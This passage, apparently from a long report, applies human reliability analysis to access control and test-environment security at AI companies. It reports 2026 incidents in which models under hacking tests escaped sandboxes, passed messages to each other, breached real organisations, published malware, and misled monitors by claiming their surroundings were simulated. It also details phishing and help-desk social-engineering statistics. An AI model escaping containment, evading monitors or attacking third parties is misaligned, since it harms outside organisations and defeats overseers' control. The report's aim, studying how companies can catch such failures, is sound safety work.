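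*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer simulation to test Sagan's three mechanisms in an organisation that keeps hiring guards until it feels secure. Security fell only when the organisation hired more guards than it could supervise, so that more of them could be working for the attackers. Shirking made the extra guards less useful but didn't reduce security by itself. Overconfidence alone also did no damage, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltration. The simulation uses no data about real guards, so it shows what follows from Sagan's ideas but not how often it happens. For access control, it suggests monitoring how many people can approve requests, because the company has to train and supervise each new approver and eventually remove them from the list.

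The Air Force faced the same question after Minot. A Defense Science Board task force made 16 recommendations within four months of the flight, and the Air Force revised its training and handling of nuclear weapons. Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board* that, three and a half years after the flight, the board found that the Air Force had made progress. The board also recommended fewer inspections of the bomber and missile units.

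## Whether an error rate holds when someone is trying to cause the error

Nobody was trying to cause the mistake at Minot. HRA analysts also assume that nobody is trying to cause the errors they estimate, and attribute them to the task and the working conditions. Someone who wants to steal access to a frontier model can choose which employee to deceive, when to do it and how many times to try.

Suppose an attacker sends a deceptive email to 100 employees, and each has a 2% chance of falling for it. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A second email to everyone raises it to 98%. If training cut each employee's chance to 0.2%, 100 emails would have only an 18% chance of at least one success, but 1,000 emails would have an 86% chance. A tenfold lower error rate reduces ordinary failures to about a tenth, but an attacker may be able to offset it by making ten times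 as many attempts.

### How often employees fall for test emails

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health who received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. In the first month, 9.7% clicked on the link. By the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had not clicked in any of the first seven months.

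The click rate across all the emails was about 12.7%. If everyone had been equally likely to click, about 66% of people would have clicked at least once. The risk was therefore somewhat concentrated in particular people, but not enough for the organisation to protect itself by watching a small group.

Click rates also depended heavily on the email, ranging from 1.8% for a notice about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. An attacker would need to send about 38 of the password notices to have an even chance of at least one click, but only two of the vacation notices.

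Training made little difference. The researchers randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, which saw only an error page after clicking. The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

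Other studies of training have had mixed results. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees who got immediate feedback after each mistake, and their susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months. But the whole workforce took part, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and easier test emails may explain some of the fall. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues sent eight simulated emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months, and Ho and colleagues report that the trained employees in that study did worse than the untrained ones. The randomised experiments are the better evidence, and they suggest a company should expect little from this kind of training.

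A click does not always give the attacker anything. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns among 19,341 university employees. About 12.5% of the emails led to a click, but in the campaigns that also asked for a password, only about 3% of recipients entered one. The 2% in the opening example is therefore realistic for a single email, even though click rates are often much higher.

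### Choosing the person and the week

An average error rate is the right figure when chance decides who handles a request. The ten reviewers in the earlier example approved 5% of improper requests on average, but one of them approved 41%. An attacker who can send every request to that reviewer has a 41% chance of approval each time. A company can bring this back to 5% by assigning reviewers at random, but an attacker who can resubmit refused requests will eventually reach the weakest reviewer.

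Hydari and colleagues found that employees who had clicked in one campaign had a 20% chance of clicking in the next, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of the gap reflected lasting differences between people. An outside attacker can't see a company's test results, but can try again with someone they have already deceived.

Timing can matter even more. In the example of the out-of-date staff directory, an attacker who waits until the directory is wrong succeeds on half of attempts, which is 19 times the average rate.

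Staff who report suspicious messages can limit the number of attempts. In Hydari and colleagues' data, staff clicked on 12.5% of the emails and reported 5.6%. Suppose an attacker contacts people one at a time and the security team blocks the attacker after the first report. If nobody both clicks and reports, a click comes first with probability 12.5 / (12.5 + 5.6), or about 69%. If reports were three times as common as clicks, that probability would be 25%. But an attacker who contacts everyone at once can succeed before anyone reads the first report.

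### Deception that costs three cents

Writing personalised messages used to take a person's time, which limited how many an attacker could send. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) had AI models write emails to 3,310 employees of a German university, using public information about each. Of these employees, 10.0% clicked, compared with about 4% of those who received generic emails. A researcher who spent seven minutes writing each of 100 emails got 24.2% of recipients to click. But the AI emails cost $0.03 each, or about $0.30 per click, while the researcher's emails took almost half an hour of expert time per click.

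These rates may be too low for a real attack, because the university had told its staff to expect a phishing exercise. The researchers also used models they could run on their own machines, and stronger models would probably have done better. In a smaller experiment with 101 participants, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding et al., 2026) found that AI-written emails and emails by human experts each got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails.

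An attacker who knows more about someone's work can write a more convincing message. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written emails that they knew were fake. They said they would click 31.9% of the time when an email mentioned only their workplace, and 43.0% of the time when the AI could also use their job, a colleague's name and a shared project. Among those who would not click, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28%. These are stated intentions, not observed behaviour, but they suggest that a well-informed attacker gets more clicks and fewer reports. Wrong details had the opposite effect and made people suspicious.

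### A help desk that reset the password

Attackers can also deceive the people who restore access for locked-out employees. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes an alleged case at Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products. In August 2023, a caller posed as an employee and asked the help desk, run by the contractor Cognizant, for new credentials. According to Clorox, the help desk reset the employee's passwords and second sign-in factor several times in one day without checking who was calling. The intruder then used the same method to get into the account of someone in IT security. Clorox puts the damage at $380 million.

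Cognizant denies responsibility, saying that it "reasonably performed" the narrow set of services Clorox hired it for and that Clorox's own security was inept. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the lawsuit includes partial transcripts of three conversations in which support staff complied without verifying the caller's identity.

Clorox says its written procedure required an identity check. A natural starting estimate for the chance of forgetting that check is 0.003, the THERP handbook's rate for skipping a step in a written procedure. The lawsuit describes at least five unchecked requests for the first account that day. At that rate, the chance of five independent slips would be about one in four trillion. If the allegations are true, skipping the check was almost certainly a habit. Such a habit can last for years without harm, because nearly everyone who calls a help desk is who they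 say they are. A company could discover it with a few test calls.

AI companies face the same risk even if they require physical security keys, because employees lose keys and someone has to replace them. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the hackers also posed as an Anthropic employee to approach American policy researchers, then tried to steal access to their cloud accounts. People with security expertise can be deceived too. *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack* (Markovic, 2026) describes how an employee of a cybersecurity company handed over a password. The company disputes the hackers' claim that they got any further.

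### The objection to multiplying probabilities

American agencies have ranked terrorist threats with the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, and vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that methods based on this formula can misdirect protective spending. One problem is that threat depends on vulnerability, because attackers prefer to attack where and when they are likely to succeed.

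Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that an estimate can change the risk it describes, because an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can respond to it. If an attacker learns that a company's analysis ranks the help desk as its weakest point, they may target it, making the ranking correct even if the analyst drew it up at random. Another attacker might expect the company to have reinforced the help desk and target a step ranked in the middle instead.

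Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can choose only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack kills a million people if nobody has prepared for it. The defender can guard heavily against one attack, which cuts the deaths from its success to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either one's success to 200,000. The table gives the expected deaths, depending on what the attacker can find out before choosing.

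| Defence | Attacker learns nothing more | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns whether each would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard heavily against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Guard heavily against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Guard lightly against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

(The last column assumes that the attacker picks A if both would work.) A conventional analysis recommends guarding against B, since B is more likely to succeed. That is best only if the attacker learns nothing more. An attacker who discovers that B would fail switches to A, which the defender has left unguarded. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad, which here means guarding lightly against both. An AI company that spends its whole budget on approvals could similarly push attackers towards its help desk.

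### Estimating success without estimating attacks

Defenders of error rates can stop trying to estimate the probability of an attack and estimate only the probability that an attempt succeeds. Ho and colleagues' 30.8%, for example, is the share of recipients who clicked on one particular email, and measuring it does not require knowing how often real attackers would send that email.

Brown and Cox foresee this reply and object that the probability of success also depends on the attacker, because a patient one waits for good conditions. Their objection is sound against an average over all conditions, but it has less force against a rate defined for specific conditions, such as how often reviewers approve requests from former project members while the directory is out of date. A company that expects patient attackers should measure that rate and plan for it, instead of using the yearly average.

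A rate like this can support a decision even if the number of attacks is unknown. Suppose test callers persuade a help desk to reset an account half the time, and calling the employee's manager first would cut this to 5%. The extra step costs $20,000 a year, and a wrongful reset costs $1 million on average. With the step, each attempt costs the company $450,000 less on average, so it pays for itself if there is at least one attempt every 22 years. The company's managers can't say how many attempts to expect, but they may well be confident that attempts are more frequent than that.

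Testers can only try the deceptions they think of, and an attacker may find a better one. If the testers' most convincing request succeeds 30% of the time, the company should assume that a determined attacker could do at least as well. The same applies when a second reviewer is added, because an attacker will try to write a request that fools both.

### People who already have access

Someone who intends to misuse access may get it without anyone making a mistake. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a small group from a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, and did not use the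 model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems. If the member was entitled to the credentials, a reviewer who made no errors would still have approved them.

Personnel screening assesses whether someone would abuse access they properly hold, which an error rate does not measure. AI companies seem to be taking that question more seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes such hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic, though counter-espionage covers much more than screening.

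Suppose one person in 1,000 would steal the weights if given access. With 200 people on the access list, the chance that at least one of them would do so is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Five more people with stale permissions would raise that chance only to 18.5%. Cutting the list to 50 people would reduce it to about 5%, and better screening would reduce the proportion of people on the list who would steal. Better reviewers would hardly change the chance of theft unless they also approved fewer people.

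Nobody knows the true proportion of thieves, and test requests can't reveal it. Screening is also hard to do well when thieves are rare. If it flags 80% of thieves and 5% of honest people, then among 1,000 applicants with one thief it flags about 51 people, nearly all of them honest. Screening may miss someone who is honest when hired and whom a foreign state recruits later.

Error rates become relevant again when a thief inside the company needs a colleague's approval. The thief knows the project names, the reviewers and the launch week, and details of this sort made Francia and colleagues' emails more convincing. A company should therefore test its second approvers with requests that a dishonest colleague could write.

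### Which estimates survive an attacker

An outsider can rarely make an administrator forget to revoke a permission, so the prediction of 5.6 missed revocations a year holds about as well with an attacker as without one. Each missed revocation does more harm, though, because an attacker will look for stale permissions. The company should therefore treat any stale permission that stays active for long as one that somebody will use.

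Approvals are different, because the attacker writes the improper request. The earlier estimate of a 16% chance of a wrong approval in a year came from 20 requests and an error rate of 0.0084. An attacker can raise both the number of requests and the error rate, so the 16% holds only for honest mistakes.

| Step | What an attacker can change | What remains of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation and periodic review | How soon somebody exploits a stale permission | The error rate and the number of stale permissions |
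| Configuration | How soon somebody finds an open folder or test environment | The error rate per change |
| Granting and second approval | The content, timing and number of improper requests | Success rates from realistic tests, as a minimum |
| Help-desk resets | The caller's story, the timing and the number of calls | Success rates from test calls, as a minimum |
| Vetting | The false identity and the evidence for it | Detection rates for the kinds of deception that testers have tried |
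| Deliberate abuse by someone with proper access | Everything, since it requires no error | Nothing, except the chance of deceiving a colleague whose approval the person needs |

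## Whether AI companies resemble the settings the methods were built for

Even when nobody is attacking, an error rate from one workplace may not hold in another. Swain and his colleagues wrote the THERP handbook for nuclear plants, where trained crews follow written procedures on equipment that changes slowly. A company that takes a starting rate from the handbook assumes that its approvers and administrators work in roughly the same way. In 2026 several AI companies published accounts of failures in their access controls and test environments, which help check that assumption.

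### What a control room has that an AI company lacks

| What HRA relies on | Nuclear control room | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Stable written procedures | Crews train on much the same procedures for years | Companies rewrite rules for access and testing within months |
| Qualified staff | The NRC examines and licenses each American operator | Nobody licenses approvers or the people who set up test environments |
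| Simulators | Crews train in a full-scale copy of the control room | There is no standard simulator, though companies can send test requests |
| Repeated tasks | Crews repeat the same tests and start-ups | Revocations repeat, but a test environment for a new model may be the first of its kind |
| Counted opportunities | Trainers know what each exercise required | Companies have published counts of model runs, but hardly any of human decisions |

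An AI company could close some of these gaps cheaply. For example, it could build its own simulator, since a copy of an approval tool costs far less than a copy of a control room. Licensing is harder to replace. It makes operators more alike, so an average error rate gives some information about each of them. At an AI company, the person who approves a request may be a security specialist who handles ten requests a day or a research manager who handles three a year.

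The harm an error can do also changes faster at an AI company than in a reactor. Engineers can calculate what happens when an operator leaves a valve closed, and the answer will be the same next year. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the company's first tests of its models' hacking skills to February 2025. If someone had left a test machine online by mistake then, the model would probably have done little with it. By 2026 the same mistake had led to break-ins at real organisations. An analyst could therefore estimate the error rate correctly and still understate the risk, unless they revise the estimate of harm for each new model.

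### Rules that change within months

In its 2024 study on securing model weights, RAND proposed five security levels, ordered by the strongest attacker a company should be able to stop. The first level covers amateurs, the third covers criminal groups and insiders, and the fifth covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. A company needs many procedures to reach the upper levels, but RAND did not define the levels by how often staff may get a procedure wrong. Before estimating error rates, an HRA analyst would have to turn a goal such as "insiders can't copy the weights" into precisely defined failures.

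AI companies' commitments have changed quickly since then. In May 2025, Anthropic's security standard still left out insiders who had standing access to the systems that process weights. In December 2025, the company published a separate framework that also covers protecting weights, and in February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The revised policy requires protection against insiders and refers to RAND's fourth level, according to thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

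Daily practice also changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, from April, the company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights. It also blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. After the incidents in July, it paused some tests, rebuilt the environments for the riskiest ones, and wrote new rules for outside testers, all in about a month.

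Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its safety goals, with twelve entries between 2 April and 19 October 2026. In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

These changes probably made the company safer, but they make error rates harder to measure. Suppose a procedure lasts six months before the company replaces it. If 400 permissions are due to end each year, the company sees 200 revocations in that time. Even if all 200 succeed, it can rule out only error rates above 3/200, or 1.5%. If 20 improper requests arrive each year, it sees ten, and refusing all ten is still compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. At the same yearly rates, a nuclear plant that kept one procedure for ten years would see twenty times as many cases.

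Old figures can remain useful after a change. For example, blocking outbound traffic doesn't affect how an administrator removes a name from a list, so a company can keep its revocation figures if it records which changes affected which steps.

A company can also remove a check for good reasons. According to the October entries in the log, Anthropic had been checking a sample of its training data against the principles it wants its models to follow. The check found nothing that other reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely, and a later re-run again found nothing. The decision may well have been right, but the drift that Carlucci and colleagues described would look the same to staff, since each check they remove has a clean record.

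### Steps that software agents now carry out

HRA was designed for tasks that people perform, and AI companies have handed many of these tasks to software. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's model Claude now writes a large majority of the company's production code. Programs review infrastructure code changes before they take effect. In August Anthropic added a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and then alerts a person. The company wants to have a system by January 2027 that investigates cyber attacks with little or no human involvement.

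The formula for the chance of at least one failure in a year also applies to programs, whose error rates are much easier to measure than people's. A company would wait 150 years for 3,000 real improper requests, but it could test a program on 3,000 invented ones in an afternoon. Programs can also write the tests. Anthropic compared an automated attacker with outside researchers trying to get past its filters for biological weapons. The automated attacker did at least as well in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days instead of weeks or months.

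The measured rate may not hold for the next version of the model, however. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a second copy adds little as a second checker. A model can mislead a program that monitors it. When Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the July incidents, those that read the model's written reasoning missed the most serious case because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. A human reviewer who reads the requester's justification first can make the same error.

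People still have to judge what the programs flag. During a freeze of about a month in the spring, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its model training environments for problems including misconfiguration. The company found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 training environments are flawed, and a program flags 90 of them along with 60 sound ones. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 20% of the valid flags, 18 flawed environments go back into use, in addition to the 10 the program missed. Halving the reviewers' error rate would reduce the total from 28 to 19, while a perfect program with the same reviewers would reduce it to 20. Automation has moved the human error to the review of flags, and HRA has no starting error rate for that task.

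### Test machines that were online

The best-documented failures of 2026 happened in tests of hacking skill. In these tests, a company gives its model a fictional target to break into, on machines that should have no connection to the internet. The company also switches off the filters that customers' versions have, to find out what the model can do.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during such tests. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one case the model published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour.

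Anthropic described the cause as a misunderstanding, which under IDHEAS-ECA is a failure of coordination between teams. Neither side knew the connection was open, and a check before the tests began would have revealed it. Anthropic later wrote that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. In an event tree, this leaves almost no chance of recovery after the first error.

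The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta also blamed Irregular for wrongly giving one of its models internet access during testing. Irregular said it had resolved the issues and was writing new standards for safe tests. If the same practice at this supplier caused the failures at both companies, an analyst should not count them as two independent errors.

Anthropic found its three incidents only because it went looking after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure on 21 July. It began searching and stopped all hacking tests on 23 July, and had identified the incidents by 24 July. None of the organisations it managed to reach had noticed the break-ins.

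Anthropic had used a software agent to search about 141,000 records, but the agent missed a set of tests that had also been online. Staff noticed the gap in August while preparing records for METR's independent review, and then found a fourth incident, from January. The connection had therefore been open at times over at least six months.

*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a second configuration error in that fourth case. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the test, but the stop command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, then reached a real organisation's machine. The session ended only when the model used up its text allowance. Each run in the four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so someone had time to intervene, but nobody was watching for the cue.

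After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence that the search catches most incidents, because one that catches only 47% would still find all four about 5% of the time. Claude took part in both this search and the earlier one, so both could have missed the same kinds of incident.

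### Warnings that people saw

In the OpenAI case the models found flaws in the company's software and broke out, so nobody had simply left a connection open. The human errors came in how staff responded to the warnings. OpenAI gave the dates in its technical report:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
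- **5 July:** Responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service. They took it offline and repaired the weaknesses they knew about.
- **7 July:** The tests resumed. The next day, agents were again on the internet.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **19 July:** OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and linked it to the break-in a day later.

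Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed anything. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that an OpenAI engineer said in an August talk that staff had not realised until then that their models had broken out a second time.

On 27 June staff had two of the things the NRC requires for recovery, a cue and enough time, since the agents did not return to the internet for another eleven days. But the responders did not understand what the cue meant. In early July the leaders of incident response did not know that agents had been passing messages to each other, although another team had seen it in May.

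Estimating a probability for the 27 June decision is much harder. A model taking a hacking test is supposed to scan and attack machines, so most alerts from such tests are probably harmless. If 99 in 100 are harmless, a responder who ignores all of them is right 99% of the time. An analyst would need to know how many alerts these staff handled and how many they judged correctly, but OpenAI's account of those weeks covers only the alerts that mattered later. OpenAI wrote that some early signals could have led to a quicker response "with the benefit of hindsight". This is the problem Dekker raised about deciding afterwards what was an error.

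Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model while it reconsidered its safety practices. Outside experts blamed the people who built the tests. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, one security executive said he would expect the leading AI companies to design systems "that assume human error".

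### People who reached restricted models

The forum group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April used credentials from one member's job at a contractor. SiliconANGLE reported that the contractor evaluates models for Anthropic, and that a source showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg. When Fortune covered the case on 23 April, the group reportedly still had access. The failure was in how the contractor and its employee protected the credentials, or in the vetting of who received them, and journalists seem to have brought it to light.

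The Next Web describes two more cases from Anthropic's August Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers its models pose. In one, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The path stayed open for several weeks and exposed Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April and cut off access within 90 minutes. Judging by the dates, this may be the same case as the forum group, so anyone counting incidents from press reports could count one failure twice.

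The larger case was a configuration error. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. Many of the outside firms that vetted these people could not have stopped someone with bad intentions.

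Anthropic then had a model check every message that contractors had sent. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate tests, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clear misuse. The error lasted eleven months and probably did no harm, as expected of a latent failure.

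The company's previous Risk Report, in February, had not treated the contractor platforms as a source of risk. An analyst working from that report would not have listed this failure, so no estimate of error rates for the listed steps would have included it. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

### What the record adds up to

| Case | Human step that failed | How the company learned of it | How long it lasted | What was counted |
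|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Nobody checked that the machines were offline | Own search, after OpenAI's disclosure | January to July 2026, at least at times | Model runs |
| OpenAI's escaped agents | Staff let a test continue after an alert | Own monitoring, after Hugging Face's disclosure | Late May to 20 July, with interruptions | Nothing that gives a rate |
| Missing biology filters at Anthropic | Someone applied an internal setting to contractors | Not reported | Eleven months | People and messages |
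| Contractors' key at Anthropic | Staff left a flaw that contractors abused | Outside tip | Several weeks | Nothing that gives a rate |
| Forum group and Mythos Preview | Contractor's credentials reached outsiders | Apparently journalists | From launch day until at least late April | Nothing that gives a rate |

The failures in these cases were assumptions that two organisations never compared, a setting that had a wider effect than its author intended, and a warning whose meaning nobody understood. These differ from the failure types in the THERP handbook, such as skipping a line in a procedure or misreading a label. As far as the accounts show, nobody made either of those errors. An analyst could use the failures in these cases to define human failure events, which is the first step of any HRA.

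The list is probably far from complete. In four of the five cases, outsiders either revealed the problem or prompted the search, which suggests that companies notice only some of their errors themselves. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the August Risk Report, Anthropic's monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. Companies also choose what to publish. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it resembled others it had already shared.

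The press has reported much larger numbers. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article from September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The incidents included attempts, some successful, to escape test environments and avoid monitoring, and most had caused no known real-world harm. Her sources also said that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more.

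These two numbers are too imprecise to give a useful incident rate. With 20,000 incidents in 900,000 runs, the rate would be about 2%, and with 90,000 in 200,000 it would be 45%. The runs also came from several companies and included tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave. For instance, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not solve any other way. All of these are rates of model behaviour, and they don't show how often people make errors, because a single error such as leaving a machine online may lead to thousands of model incidents or to none.

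The only published count of opportunities for something close to an access failure is Anthropic's 141,006 runs, six of which led to the three break-ins it first disclosed. The table shows how much the rate depends on what counts as an opportunity. Anthropic has published only the figures in the last row, and the numbers of suppliers and environments are invented.

| One opportunity is | Errors | Opportunities | Rate |
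|---|---|---|---|
| An agreement with an outside testing company | 1 misunderstanding | 10 (assumed) | 10% |
| The set-up of a test environment | 4 environments left online | 500 (assumed) | 0.8% |
| A run by a model | 6 runs that reached real organisations | 141,006 | 0.004% |

The set-up row is closest to what HRA estimates, because a person or team sets up an environment and can get it wrong. But if a single misunderstanding left all four environments online, treating them as four independent errors would make the estimate look more certain than it is. The last row shows how often a model broke into a real system, a rate that would fall if the company ran more tests on properly sealed machines.

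In a letter of 2 September, Greg Casar, a member of Congress, asked Anthropic for some of the missing figures (Casar 2026). He complained that the company had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year, or fully explained which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered. He also asked whether anyone had been responsible for reviewing the network logs. An HRA analyst would start with that question, because a check always fails if nobody is assigned to do it.

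### What reporting laws and audits will add

Three American states have passed laws that will make some of these failures public or at least known to regulators. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) sets out the main duties. California's law has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and gives them 72 hours to report. A similar law takes effect in Illinois at the same time.

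These laws will produce counts of errors only for severe events. California's definition covers unauthorised access to model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, so it could exclude a stale permission, a wrong approval or even a quiet theft of the weights. The laws also won't provide the number of opportunities for error, which is needed to calculate a rate and was missing from nuclear plants' event reports too.

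Short deadlines also mean that first reports will often be wrong. Anthropic disclosed three incidents a week after it began looking for them, and called them closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. Six weeks later, it had found a fourth and concluded that the models had also been reckless and had ignored evidence that their targets were real. A 72-hour report on the same events would have contained even less. Anyone who builds a database from such reports will need to correct the recorded causes later.

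Audits could supply more information. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. These commitments are voluntary, but Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, which Morrison Foerster (2026) describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as a first for an American state.

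Unlike an outsider, an auditor with access to personnel records can list the permissions that should have ended and count those that did not. But an auditor who checks only 25 revocations and finds no faults can rule out only error rates above about 11%. If all six companies each had 400 revocations a year, used the same deadline and let auditors check every one, a year without a fault would rule out an average error rate above 1 in 800.

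Nothing yet requires auditors to count in this way. An audit of internal controls may ask only whether a procedure exists and whether staff followed it in a few examples. The standards due in January would be the natural place to require companies to record the number of occasions as well as the failures. Companies do not yet even have an agreed rule for what to disclose. According to Muncaster, OpenAI said in September that there was no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour by models and that it was working on one.

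### How HRA has moved into other fields

Analysts have taken HRA into new fields before, with mixed results. Railways and the oil industry have their own versions of existing methods, and both had long accident records and tasks that changed little from year to year. In information security, HEART's causes of error applied, but its probabilities did not.

Human error is harder to estimate for newer nuclear technology. Few advanced reactors have run long enough to supply data on operators' errors, so Radziszewski and Sakurahara had to invent their data. Some small reactors are also designed to be moved. Crews of the American military's Project Pele reactor, for example, will have to prepare it for transport by truck and reconnect it afterwards, and there is no long record of errors in this work.

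But an analyst can divide preparing a reactor for transport into tasks that people have done for decades, such as tightening bolts, closing valves, inspecting a load and working through a checklist. The handbook figures were made for tasks like these. A commercial reactor would also need an NRC-approved transport package, so the procedure would probably stay the same long enough to collect data on it.

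Some of the work at AI companies can be divided in the same way. Revoking a permission is a short sequence of familiar actions, and it resembles the reactor crew's checklist more than other work at an AI company. Setting up a test environment for a new model is different. An open valve in a reactor is harmless until water flows through it, whereas a model told to solve a hacking exercise may try every connection it can find. People may leave connections open about as often as they leave valves open, but an open connection is more likely to have consequences, and how likely depends on the model.

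Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, which could make this task easier to study. If testers logged each check, every set-up would count as an opportunity for error and every open connection found as an error. After 1,000 set-ups with eight open connections, the company could estimate the error rate at between about 0.4% and 1.5%. The log would not include open connections that the check missed, so the company would also need to leave a few open on purpose, with no real network behind them, and see how many the testers found.
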